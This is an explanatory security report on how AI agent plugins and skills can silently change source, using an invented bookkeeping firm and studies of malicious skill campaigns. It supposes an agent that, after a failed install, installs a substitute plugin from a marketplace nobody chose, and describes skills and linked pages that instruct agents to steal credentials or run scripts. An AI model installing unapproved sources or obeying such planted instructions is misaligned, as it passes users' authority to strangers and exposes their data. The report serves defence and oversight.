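# Silent changes of plugin source in AI agents: the security risk and the approval controls

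## Plugins, marketplaces and how an agent fetches them

An AI agent is software in which a language model runs commands, edits files and calls online services to finish a task for a user. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which programmers use to write and maintain software. A plugin is an installable bundle of instructions, code and connections that gives an agent a new ability, such as reading a firm's invoices. Most plugins are written by someone other than the user. The client, the application in which the agent runs, downloads a plugin's files from the location listed in a catalogue and may return there later for a newer version.

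A user who installs a plugin therefore trusts whoever controls that location, but afterwards mostly sees and types only a name. If that name later points to a different location, or the location gets a new owner, the agent can run a stranger's code without anyone having chosen to run it. How clients find, copy and load plugins determines whether this can happen and at which point a check could stop it.

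### What a plugin contains and what it may do

In Claude Code, a plugin is a directory, usually with a manifest, a short file that names the plugin. Anthropic lists the components the directory can hold, which include skills, commands, hooks and MCP servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. A command is a stored instruction that the user runs by name. The client runs a hook automatically at a fixed point in its working cycle, such as after every file edit, without the model choosing it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. The server may run on the user's machine or at a web address that someone else operates.

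An enabled plugin is active in every session, even if the user never uses it. The model receives the names and descriptions of the plugin's skills on every turn, the plugin's MCP servers run during the session, and its hooks run whenever their events occur. A project can list its MCP servers in `.mcp.json`, but plugins add others, so, as Anthropic warns, that file does not list every server a session can load.

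Anthropic says that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you", so the plugin gets no separate account with fewer rights. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), an article for Red Hat's developer site, explains that third-party code gains full access to the user's terminal, local files and environment variables (settings in which programs often keep passwords and access keys). Kapner adds that the ecosystem has no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox around a running plugin. The claim about vetting is slightly too broad, since Anthropic has described automated validation and safety screening for the plugins in its community marketplace. A marketplace that a colleague or contractor publishes has no such screening unless its owner builds it.

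According to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*, Codex skips a plugin's hooks, even after the user installs or enables the plugin, until the user has reviewed and trusted "the current hook definition". This wording suggests that an edited hook needs a fresh review. The rule does not cover the plugin's skills or MCP servers, for which Codex has separate settings. OpenAI also keeps plugins with hooks out of its public directory.

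### One install, step by step

In an invented example, a small firm uses an agent for its bookkeeping, with Claude Code as the client software. The agent depends on a plugin named "invoice-reader", which the firm gets from a marketplace named "team-tools". The firm's IT contractor keeps team-tools on GitHub, a site that hosts repositories (folders of files whose history the program git records). The plugin is in a second repository, which belongs to its developer.

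Someone at the firm first adds the marketplace with the command `/plugin marketplace add`, followed by an address. The address can be a GitHub repository, a git repository on another host, a folder on the same machine or the web address of a catalogue file. Claude Code fetches the catalogue and registers it under the name given in the catalogue, but does not install any plugins yet.

The catalogue is a file called `marketplace.json`. Anthropic requires it to have a name, an owner and a list of plugins, each with a name and a source. Anthropic calls a marketplace "a catalog, not a hosted store". The team-tools marketplace has to give invoice-reader's location, but it doesn't have to contain any of the plugin's code.

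The user then asks for `invoice-reader@team-tools`. Claude Code looks up the entry and reads its source, which can take several forms:

- a path inside the marketplace's own directory;
- another git repository, or a subdirectory of one;
- a zip file, which the client downloads over HTTPS;
- a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code;
- a command that runs on the user's machine and produces the plugin's directory.

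The last form runs a command before there is any plugin to inspect, so Claude Code shows the command and prompts the user to accept it.

According to Anthropic, when a user runs the install command inside a session, Claude Code opens a pane with the plugin's details before installing it. There the user can read what the plugin will add and choose whether it applies to one person or to everyone who works in the repository. But for a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the pane may show only that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Team-tools is a custom marketplace, so the bookkeeper may have to decide without seeing what the plugin will add.

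Once the user confirms, the client fetches the files and caches a copy on the machine. It also installs any plugins that invoice-reader declares as dependencies, and a dependency can name a different marketplace. Codex works in much the same way and stores its copy under a path made up of the marketplace name, plugin name and version. The path does not include the address the files came from.

The plugin can be used once the client loads it, at the next start or after a reload. Its skills then appear with the plugin's name in front, as `/invoice-reader:` followed by the skill's name.

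Running `claude plugin install` in a command-line shell, outside any session, installs a plugin without showing the details pane. Recent versions also accept the address of a new marketplace in the same command. If a user supplies a new address inside a session, Claude Code shows the resolved address and asks for confirmation before adding the marketplace. According to Anthropic, the shell command adds it without confirmation, although an organisation's policy checks still apply. Agents routinely run shell commands, so an agent can also install plugins this way, subject to any permission the client requires before running a command.

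### Two sources behind one name

Invoice-reader now depends on two repositories. The firm typed in the location of the team-tools repository, but it probably never looked at the repository that the entry for invoice-reader points to. Different people control the two repositories, and either can change without the other changing.

If the developer pushes new code to the plugin's repository, and the catalogue entry names that repository without fixing a version, the next person to install the plugin gets the new code without any action by the contractor. The contractor can also edit the entry to point to a different repository. `invoice-reader@team-tools` then becomes a different program, even though the developer's code has not changed. Such an edit is simple to make. Anthropic explains that the owner of a marketplace updates it by pushing changes to its repository, after which users refresh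 their local copies.

The catalogue can also alter a plugin without redirecting it. By default, according to Anthropic's documentation, a marketplace entry can add commands and skills to a plugin that has its own manifest. If the entry and the manifest both define hooks for the same event, the entry's hooks replace the manifest's. A reviewer who reads every file in the developer's repository could therefore approve a plugin that differs from the one the firm's machines will run.

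Some arrangements tie the two sources together. When a plugin's catalogue entry is a path inside the marketplace's own directory, the catalogue and the plugin share one repository and one owner. In its community marketplace, Anthropic has instead pinned each plugin in the catalogue to a specific commit (one recorded state of a repository), so new code from a plugin's author doesn't reach users until the catalogue also changes.

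Neither arrangement covers a remote MCP server. The plugin's files contain only the server's address, so the operator can change what runs there without changing either repository.

### How an update arrives

An update repeats the later steps of an install, with fewer questions for the user. When automatic updating is on for a marketplace, Claude Code refreshes the marketplace's catalogue after a session starts and updates the on-disk copies of plugins installed from it. The running session keeps the versions it has already loaded. Once the new files are in place, the user sees a notice that a plugin has been updated, with an offer to reload. The next session loads the new version even if the user does not reload.

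An author can slow this down by putting a version number in the manifest, since Claude Code then normally keeps the installed copy until the number changes. But the author controls the number, so it gives the user no say.

Older descriptions of which marketplaces update automatically are misleading. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces*, an earlier version of the current instructions, listed automatic updates as on by default for official marketplaces and off for third-party and local ones. Anthropic now makes exceptions to both defaults. For Codex, OpenAI documents a command for upgrading a git marketplace manually, but states no automatic default for those marketplaces or for the public directory. When an administrator imports a marketplace from GitHub into a ChatGPT workspace, the shared account of an organisation, OpenAI turns on daily synchronisation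 by default. The table compares these defaults with that of Auggie, Augment Code's command-line agent, which is the most permissive of the group.

| Client and kind of marketplace | Automatic updates by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: `claude-plugins-official` and most other official marketplaces | On |
| Claude Code: the official `knowledge-work-plugins` and `first-party-plugins` | Off |
| Claude Code: marketplaces that a user adds from claude.ai | On |
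| Claude Code: community, third-party and local marketplaces | Off |
| Codex: git marketplaces and the public directory | No default stated |
| ChatGPT workspace: marketplaces imported from GitHub | On, daily |
| Auggie: all installed marketplaces | On, at each interactive start |

OpenAI says that during a marketplace refresh Codex can install or refresh the files of plugins named in its configuration, even those the user has disabled. It does not say what triggers a refresh, so the Codex row cannot safely be read as "off". In the ChatGPT workspace, the import brings in every valid plugin without a separate approval for each, and OpenAI tells administrators that later synchronisations can add new ones. A workspace may therefore contain plugins that its administrator has not reviewed.

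Team-tools is a third-party marketplace, so its automatic updates are off in Claude Code unless someone turns them on. This protects machines that already have invoice-reader, but not a new laptop, where a first install fetches whatever the catalogue entry resolves to that day. Refreshing a catalogue is also separate from updating a plugin. Running `claude plugin marketplace update` in the shell without naming a marketplace refreshes every catalogue but leaves installed plugins at their current versions. The firm can therefore still have the old copy of invoice-reader when the catalogue entry already points elsewhere, and the change will take effect only at the next plugin update.

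### What Agent Plugins 1.0 settles

Until recently each client had its own package layout, so an author who wanted to support several clients kept several copies of a plugin. On 6 August 2026 a group of companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open specification for a common package. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* lists the publishers as GitHub, AWS, Anysphere (which makes the code editor Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and reports that Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) lists VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Kiro as compatible clients. Claude Code is not on that list, though Codex accepts manifests in Claude's format.

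Under the specification, a package has a manifest at the top of its directory, skills in a `skills/` folder, and an `mcp.json` file that declares its MCP servers. Hooks, commands and anything else specific to one client go in a directory named after that client, which other clients ignore. GitHub Copilot, for example, loads hooks from its own directory, so someone who tries a package in Codex may not see everything it would run in Copilot.

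Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, say that the specification covers only the package format. It defines no way to install or distribute a plugin, no permission model, no requirement for a sandbox and no verification of trust or provenance (evidence of who built a plugin and from what). They justify these omissions by saying that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That is a fair defence of a packaging format, and Kirschner explicitly leaves the same matters to each client. But it does not solve the problem of changing sources, because a minimal manifest contains only the specification's version and a name, so two unrelated publishers can each release a valid package called invoice-reader.

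### The install that fails

The firm buys a new laptop and asks its agent to process the month's invoices. Invoice-reader is missing, so the agent tries to install it from team-tools, but the install fails because the contractor mistyped the developer's repository in the catalogue. The usual check, Claude Code's validation command, would not have caught the error because it reads only files inside the marketplace directory, and the client doesn't contact a remote source until somebody installs the plugin.

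For a related error, in which Claude Code cannot find a plugin in any marketplace, Anthropic advises users to refresh the official marketplace, or add it if it is missing, and try again. The equivalent here would be to refresh team-tools. This would keep the source the firm chose, but the invoices would have to wait until the contractor corrected the entry. To finish its task, the agent searches and finds a plugin called invoice-reader in another marketplace.

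Little prevents this. If the firm has already added the other marketplace, the plugin's name alone may be enough to install it. *ClaudeCode.Plugin*, the documentation of a programming library for controlling Claude Code, describes an install by bare name as a search of all configured marketplaces. If the firm has not added the marketplace, the shell command can add it and install the plugin together. The full identifier in the settings will no longer end in `@team-tools`, which a careful reader could notice, but the session itself may look the same. Claude Code takes a skill's prefix from the plugin's own manifest, not from the marketplace, so either plugin's skills can appear under `/invoice-reader:`. The name does not show whether the new plugin is the same developer's work in a second catalogue or a stranger's.

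## What counts as a silent change of source

The plugin that the bookkeeping firm chose and the one its agent found in another marketplace are both called invoice-reader, so the firm needs more than the name to tell them apart.

### The facts that identify a plugin

Six facts together identify a plugin well enough to show when its source has changed. The table lists them for invoice-reader as the firm first installed it.

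| Fact | Value for invoice-reader | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `invoice-reader` | The developer, though anyone else can publish a plugin under the same name |
| Marketplace | team-tools | The user or the agent, by installing from another catalogue |
| Location | The developer's repository on GitHub | The contractor, by editing the catalogue entry |
| Controlling party | The developer | The developer, by handing the repository over, or an intruder, by taking it |
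| Exact content | The files at one commit, plus anything the catalogue entry adds | The developer and the contractor |
| Material fetched at run time | Answers from a remote MCP server, or web pages that a skill tells the agent to read | Whoever runs the server or the page |

Team-tools has its own location (the contractor's repository) and its own controlling party (the contractor), and these can change too. The same is true of every server or web page the plugin relies on.

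The controlling party is whoever can in practice decide what a location serves. This is usually the account owner, but a thief with the owner's password has the same control over the repository. A definition limited to the registered owner would not cover the theft.

A change of source happens when a location or party other than the one the approver last accepted begins to serve the same plugin name, marketplace name or task. The approver is the user or administrator entitled to consent. The definition includes tasks because an agent that cannot install a firm's chosen plugin, invoice-reader, might install one called receipt-parser instead. A party the firm never chose would then be reading its invoices, even though both plugin names still refer to the same sources as before.

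A change of source is silent if the approver made no specific, informed decision to accept it. Claude Code's notice that a plugin has been updated does not alter this, because it appears after the new files are in place. Neither does a log entry. The agent's judgment that the new plugin is suitable does not count as approval, because the agent is never an approver. General permissions are harder to classify. By turning on automatic updates for team-tools, the firm agrees to take later versions from a contractor and a developer it knows. That agreement probably does not extend to whoever controls the two repositories next year.

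### Ordinary updates, and plugins that were harmful from the start

When the developer of invoice-reader fixes a bug and pushes the new code, only the exact content changes. This is an ordinary update. It may arrive without warning or break something, but the firm still depends on the party it chose.

A plugin that was malicious from the start involves no change of source. The best-known case is ClawHavoc, a 2026 campaign on ClawHub, the marketplace for the self-hosted AI assistant OpenClaw. According to the security news site The Hacker News, the security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12 per cent. Koi attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc. The documentation for these skills looked professional and listed a prerequisite to install first, which was a program that stole passwords and other data. Koi's figures do not show how many people installed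 a malicious skill.

Comparing the installed skill with the approved one would have shown no difference, because the user had approved the malware itself. The missing control was a review before the first install. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old upload a skill.

Counts of malicious repositories can mix sources that were malicious from the start with legitimate sources that changed later. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a campaign named TrojanPony, for which the security company AIR had counted 487 public repositories by 26 November 2026. Hundreds of these held copies of well-known skills, to which the attackers had added malware and a word such as "improved". Another twenty belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token, which works like a password, the attackers had stolen. The source changed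 only for people who already relied on that developer's repositories, since those who installed one of the copies had chosen a malicious source to begin with.

### The agent picks another marketplace

The firm's agent started searching because an install failed, and broken catalogue entries are common. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, two other marketplaces and GitHub. They also found 21,800 skills that the marketplaces' indexes still listed but that were no longer in the repositories. An agent that follows such an entry finds nothing to install and has to stop, ask or look elsewhere.

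There is no known case of an agent, unprompted, replacing its user's chosen marketplace with another. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the switch could look to the user like any other install, and a user who did notice would have little reason to report it if no harm followed.

The closest evidence concerns the search an agent would do before switching sources. The company Island studied FakeGit, a set of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which were disguised as skills or MCP servers. It then tested whether agents would find these repositories without a link. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that when Island asked for a free MCP server for Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their top pick. When Island asked for a free "cinematic prompt"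 skill, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but also passed on the installation steps of a malicious one in the same run. In other runs, Claude Code inspected the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

Strictly speaking, no source changed in these tests. Island's testers had no approved source for the task, so they asked the agent to find one. The agent recommended a source, but there is no report that it installed anything. Island's statement, quoted in The Hacker News' *FakeGit Campaign Uses 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread SmartLoader Malware* (2026), ends with the agent giving the attacker's instructions to the user. The article itself goes further than that statement and describes agents that do what the attacker wants with no human involved.

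The tests do not give a rate either, because neither article states how many runs Island made. Island counted more than 14 million file downloads from about 200 of the repositories, but this count does not separate downloads prompted by an agent's advice from the rest.

The tests show that an agent looking for a missing ability can mistake a hostile repository for a suitable one. The bookkeeping firm's agent can also run install commands, so it could recommend and install such a repository in a single step.

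### A publisher alters a plugin that people already trust

The npm package postmark-mcp contained an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service. In September 2025 Koi reported that version 1.0.16 of the package sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. The fifteen earlier versions had worked as described. Koi put downloads at about 1,500 a week and made a rough estimate that some 300 organisations were using the package, which assumed that about a fifth of the downloads led to active use.

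Postmark-mcp kept the same name, location and publisher in version 1.0.16, so by the definition above this was a hostile update and not a change of source. The contractor, by contrast, could change the source of invoice-reader by pointing its catalogue entry at another repository. The distinction matters because a client that compared only addresses and owners would have let version 1.0.16 through. Detecting the change required comparing the new code with the old before running it. For users, though, the result is much the same as with a change of source, because they had never agreed to a program that copied the email it sent to a stranger.

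A larger campaign of the same kind became public in August 2026 on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports findings by Zenity Labs, a security research group, that attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After the copies had been downloaded a good number of times, the attackers added instructions telling agents to collect passwords, access keys and configuration files and send them out.

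Zenity reported more than 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills. That figure is a cumulative count of installs, not users, and Zenity could not say how many people lost data. It probably includes installs from the harmless period, and a machine that never fetched the later version would not have received the added instructions. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but copies already installed stay on users' machines until they delete them.

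The skills.sh campaign looks much like ClawHavoc, since the publishers apparently meant to steal from the beginning. The two differ in what the files contained at the moment of approval. A careful reader could have found the false prerequisite in a ClawHavoc skill, but would have found a working skill under a slightly wrong name in an early skills.sh copy. Because an approver can't see a publisher's intentions, the definition sorts cases by what the approver could have inspected.

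### Someone takes over the repository

A repository's address on GitHub includes the owner's account name. If the owner renames the account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but the old account name becomes available. A stranger who claims it may be able to create a repository at the old address, and users who follow that address from an outdated catalogue will then reach the stranger's repository. GitHub prevents reuse of the names of repositories whose downloads have passed a certain threshold, but less popular ones remain exposed.

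Holzbauer's group looked for skills in this position. They reserved the abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would have let a new owner reuse the repository addresses, but they did not take over any repositories. GitHub would have allowed reuse for seven repositories, and marketplace entries for 121 skills pointed to them. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills, in five repositories, and the marketplace SkillsDirectory listed the other 44, in two.

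The potential reach was mostly small. Among the exposed skills on Skills.sh, the median had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032, though these are again downloads rather than distinct users. The number of exposed repositories may be higher, because Holzbauer and colleagues tested only those that at least five GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). ClawHub largely avoids the problem by distributing its own copies. The other two marketplaces' install tools fetch skills directly from GitHub, and evidently did not check that the listed address still belonged to the original publisher.

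AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a report on a flaw that let altered code past the pins in several clients, gives a much larger number. Referring to the company's earlier SkillJacking research, it describes 925 skills as "hijacked out from under their maintainers", with 134,000 agents affected. Both totals appear in one sentence, which doesn't explain how AIR counted them. It is also unclear from that sentence whether criminals had already taken these skills or AIR had shown that someone could. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* repeats AIR's figures without an independent count.

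The two studies' results therefore can't be added together or used to check each other. The finding of seven repositories is firmer because Holzbauer's group described the test and its limits. It is evidence of a vulnerability, but doesn't show that anyone had exploited it.

An attacker can also take over an account without changing its name or owner. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the security firm Aikido counted 8,093 repositories to which attackers added malicious commits between 10 and 12 November 2026, using 4,833 compromised GitHub accounts. The attackers wanted passwords and cloud keys and did not specifically target agent plugins. But anyone who fetched code from one of these repositories while the malicious commits were in place received the attackers' code from the correct address, under the correct owner's name.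 In 1,343 repositories, the malicious commits carried names other than the owner's, including those of collaborators and automated accounts, so checking the author's name on a commit would have helped little.

The attackers then restored the repositories to hide the attack. In one documented case the malicious file appeared at 14:01 and was gone by 14:05, and in the projects of a package called redock the attackers reversed their changes after about 50 seconds. A change of source can begin and end between two inspections. A machine that updated during those minutes still has the attackers' version, even though the repository looks clean the next day.

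### Linked material changes after review

A plugin's behavior can change without any change to its files if one of them sends the agent to a web page for instructions. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News, AIR got the skill accepted into a marketplace repository with around 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill directed the agent to install the Stitch software by following documentation at an outside address, which resembled a Stitch site but belonged to AIR.

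At first the link led to Google's documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including tools from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. These scanners check the files in the package but not the pages they link to. Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script.

The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count about 26,000 agents. AIR may not have removed repeated addresses, so the figure may be higher than the number of people. Nobody has independently confirmed it, and AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. The company later wrote that it had "seized control" of the agents. It may have been able to do so, but the script did not take control of them.

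The method is better established than the count. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the traces on GitHub, including the proposal to add the skill, the review and the file itself. He found no malicious line in the file. Its instructions were to treat the linked documentation as the final authority, install whatever was missing and not trouble the user with the details. Hoppe argues that an honest author might write exactly this for new software, and that only the address was wrong. Help Net Security, relaying AIR's account, reports that the plugin was later removed, but Hoppe found the file still available on 23 September.

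Under this definition, the source did not change, because AIR had controlled the address from the first day. Only the linked content changed. Users did not know that the address belonged to AIR and not Google. If the marketplace's reviewers had recorded who owned each outside address in the skill, they would have seen an unfamiliar name before AIR replaced anything.

The same arrangement could produce a true change of source without any bad intent by the author. For example, a developer might link to a documentation site whose registration later lapses, and a stranger might buy the address. Remote MCP servers carry the same risk, since a new owner can answer the agent's requests from the old address. In both cases, comparing the plugin's files would show no difference.

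### Hard cases

A mirror is a copy of a repository or registry at another address. Suppose the firm's client fetches invoice-reader from a mirror, and every byte matches the version the firm approved. The source has changed, because the location and the party are both new. The change is harmless for this fetch, because identical files behave the same way and the approver has nothing new to decide. But if the client also takes the next version from the mirror, the mirror's operator will choose what the firm runs.

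A rule that required approval whenever identical files came from a second address would trigger very often. Of the 296,389 skills that Holzbauer's group downloaded, about a fifth duplicated one they already had from another marketplace or from GitHub. But an identical copy can still be malicious. Help Net Security reports that some public registries copied the descriptions of FakeGit repositories in full, including the malicious download links. A mirror can also preserve a bad version. During the November attacks, a proxy server that stores modules for the Go programming language cached a malicious commit of a module called gocurl, and it could go on serving it after the original repository was clean again.

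When a repository is renamed, its location changes but the party controlling it stays the same. If the developer of invoice-reader renames her account, GitHub's forwarding keeps the old address working and the firm notices nothing. The definition counts this as a change of source, but an approver who can confirm that the same person holds both addresses can safely accept it. The danger comes later, if someone else claims the old name and the forwarding ends. A client that follows the forwarding without recording where it leads cannot detect this second change. If the contractor enters the new address in the catalogue soon after the rename, new installs no longer depend on the old one.

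A maintainer's handover is more contentious. A developer may retire and pass the repository to a successor without changing the name, address or files. This is still a change of source because a new party controls the plugin, even if the handover is friendly and a competent successor serves users better than an abandoned project would. The developer can agree to give up control, but she can't decide for the firm whom it should trust. An honest handover also looks the same from outside as a sale to a malicious buyer, at least until the next release.

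The definition is also hard to apply to large projects. Read literally, it makes each new maintainer who can change the files a new controlling party, so a project with forty maintainers might change its source every month. It is more sensible to treat the organisation as the party and ask whether control of it has changed. However, a single hostile newcomer in a large team would then not count as a change of source, and only an inspection of the content would catch what that person did.

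A configuration file may tell the client to try a second registry when the first doesn't answer. During an outage, the plugin's name then resolves to a different location run by a different party, so the source has changed until the outage ends. This change is silent if the fallback came with the client's default settings, or if a colleague added it to a project file that the approver never read. If the approver chose that registry as the fallback, knowing who runs it, the change is not silent, even though nobody is asked when it happens. The agent's search for a replacement invoice-reader was in effect a fallback too, except that nobody had chosen the second source beforehand.

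An administrator's decision can surprise the user without being silent. Suppose the firm's IT contractor administers its agents and switches every machine to a different invoice plugin overnight. The next morning, the bookkeeper finds an unfamiliar plugin that they never agreed to. If the firm has given the contractor the authority to choose sources, his informed decision is enough to approve the change. The bookkeeper may have a fair complaint about not being told, but the change didn't require their consent.

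The answer changes if the contractor never made that decision. Suppose the daily synchronisation of a ChatGPT workspace brings in a new plugin that takes over processing the firm's invoices, from a developer he has never heard of. The plugin is installed under his authority, but the change of source is silent for both him and the bookkeeper.

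## Why a change of source without consent is dangerous

A silent change of source often does no harm. The unfamiliar developer whose plugin now processes the firm's invoices may be honest. But the firm now depends on that developer without having decided to, and it would probably not notice if he were dishonest. The argument for calling this dangerous has five premises:

1. A plugin acts with the user's authority.
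2. The user trusted a particular party with that authority.
3. A change of source passes the authority to another party.
4. The user cannot see the change from the agent's normal behaviour.
5. The effect lasts into later sessions.

Choosing a source therefore grants authority (premises 1 to 3), and an agent may propose such a grant but not make it. The approver has to decide beforehand because users may not spot a bad source at once or be able to undo everything it has done (premises 4 and 5).

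### 1. A plugin acts with the user's authority

A plugin runs as the user, so installing one adds no new rights to the machine. It does add what *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes as standing, meaning that from then on a skill's text can direct the agent without the user confirming each action. The skill's author can now try to use anything the agent can already reach. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

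Pandey's group used a language model to infer, from every file of 6,309 skills on two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, what each skill could make an agent do. By this analysis, half could run shell commands, 35 per cent could read files, and 13 per cent could access passwords or access keys. 397 skills could both access credentials and send data out. When an agent ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment, it invoked a shell with only 518 of them, about one in twelve, though a single run uses few of a skill's functions.

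A plugin's source matters much less if the plugin runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what code can reach. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) proves that a skill cannot gain more authority than follows from its declared capabilities, provided that the environment enforces them. A firm with such an environment could limit invoice-reader to the invoice folder and keep it away from passwords, whoever controlled the source. But Bhardwaj surveyed OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills and MCP in early 2026 and found no formal capability model that restricts a skill to the capabilities it declares.

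A sandbox also has to allow whatever the task needs. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that told agents to copy messages to the attacker without asking or telling the user. A sandbox that lets an email skill send email would not stop this unless it also checked every recipient. Similarly, a dishonest invoice-reader could report a false bank account number without touching anything outside the invoice folder. The sandbox limits how much a bad source can take or damage, but the user still has to trust the source within those limits.

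### 2. The user trusted a particular party

The firm installed invoice-reader because its contractor listed it. The firm has reason to trust him because he has done good work before and it can question or dismiss him. None of this applies to a stranger who takes over the plugin's repository.

A change of source can harm users even if they rarely read plugin code, as is probably the case. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises users to read a third party's skill in full before using it, but a bookkeeper, for example, is unlikely to do so, and a quick reading might miss malicious code. Liu's group found a malicious copy of a presentation skill that shared 98.3 per cent of its text with the original. The original had 484 lines and the copy 487, and the three extra lines made the agent run a script that secretly uploaded the user's files.

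A user who cannot judge a plugin's code has little to rely on except who supplies it. Someone able to audit every version would lose much less from a change of source, because they could audit the new party's version too. Popularity is an unreliable guide to safety. On skillsmp, Pandey and colleagues found signs of malice in 5.8 per cent of the skills with the fewest stars and 6.6 per cent of those with the most. On ClawHub, the rate was 2.0 per cent among the most downloaded skills and 4.6 per cent among the least downloaded.

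The objection does hold for a user who installed the first search result without knowing its publisher. That user never trusted a particular party, so a change of source replaces one unknown publisher with another. How much this matters depends on how likely the new publisher is to be hostile.

### 3. A change of source passes the authority to another party

No study has measured how often the new party is malicious after a plugin's source changes. The closest available figure is the share of skills on offer that are malicious, which is relevant to an agent that picks replacements from public registries.

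Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp, in January 2026. Automated checks flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the team ran these in isolated containers with decoy passwords. Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 627 of the skills collected.

Suppose that the agents of a large organisation make 2,000 unvetted choices from this pool, and that each choice is equally likely to fall on any skill. The chance of at least one malicious choice is:

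1 − (1 − 157/98,380)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The organisation should expect about three malicious skills. For a small firm that makes twenty choices, the same formula gives about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least one.

The result depends on the rate of malicious skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a lower rate, 82 hidden malicious skills among 134,934 from three marketplaces, but people reviewed only a sample of the skills that its detector flagged. The table repeats the calculation with several rates.

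| Pool | Confirmed malicious | Share | Chance of at least one in 2,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, both registries | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | 96% |
| The same study, skillsmp only | 136 of 73,193 | 0.19% | 98% |
| The same study, skills.rest only | 21 of 25,187 | 0.08% | 81% |
| The same study, without the most active attacker | 72 of 98,295 | 0.07% | 77% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 82 of 134,934 | 0.06% | 70% |

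Raw scanner alerts would give far higher figures, but they are a bad basis for this calculation. ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8 per cent of its skills. When Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases from several sources with the software projects around them, only 15 still looked suspicious.

The risk of choosing a malicious skill depends on what someone is looking for, partly because such skills come in clusters. A single attacker made 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each imitating a different brand, so someone looking for a tool from one of those brands runs a much higher risk than someone looking for a writing guide. According to *Technical Report* (2026), which describes a scan of ClawHub and skills.sh, attackers often upload many malicious skills at once and republish copies under new names, so one careless search can turn up several of them.

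The set of malicious skills also changes. The registries removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days of Liu's report, while attackers kept publishing new ones. The original count was also too low. Liu's group rechecked a tenth of the suspicious skills it had not confirmed as malicious, and 1.9 per cent of these were attacks it had missed. If that sample is typical, the group missed about 80 in all.

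A takeover is even less like a random draw. An attacker claims an abandoned repository because agents still fetch from it, whereas a retiring developer who hands over to a colleague has probably chosen someone competent. The 96 per cent figure does not measure the risk in either case, but it does show that a risk too small to worry about in one choice becomes close to a certainty when an organisation lets its agents choose thousands of times.

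### Whether the agent would choose better

An agent may also judge sources better than its user, since it can read every file in a plugin within minutes. Some experiments support this. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested five models on 401 harmful installation requests each. Four models accepted none, and the fifth accepted 22.

The same models did much worse on equally harmful requests when a note from another skill first indicated that the material had passed review. One model then accepted 25 per cent of the harmful installs, and the other four accepted between 97 and 100 per cent.

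Publishers can also influence an agent's choice through their own wording. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) took 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top twenty in each of five categories such as email and tax. They changed only the text of SKILL.md, the file that describes a skill and holds its instructions. The code stayed the same, so an altered skill was no better at its task than the original.

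The first tests covered discovery, the stage at which a registry ranks skills for a search. Adding a short phrase to a skill raised its score in 86 per cent of cases under an OpenAI model that matches texts by meaning. Ranked against the top twenty skills in its category, the altered skill reached the top ten 80 per cent of the time and the top three 56 per cent. The top-three result is more striking, because chance alone would put a skill in the top ten about half the time but in the top three only about 15 per cent. When the ranking also counted downloads, as ClawHub's does, altered skills with a typical number of downloads still beat the baseline in 74 per cent of cases.

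In the next test, an agent had to choose between the original skill and a copy with one extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, used directive language, or claimed that the skill was actively maintained or trustworthy. Each of four models made 2,000 choices, covering four versions of the sentence and five user requests for each skill. If the wording had no effect, the models would have picked the copy half the time. They picked it 77.6 per cent of the time on average, and each model picked it more than half the time.

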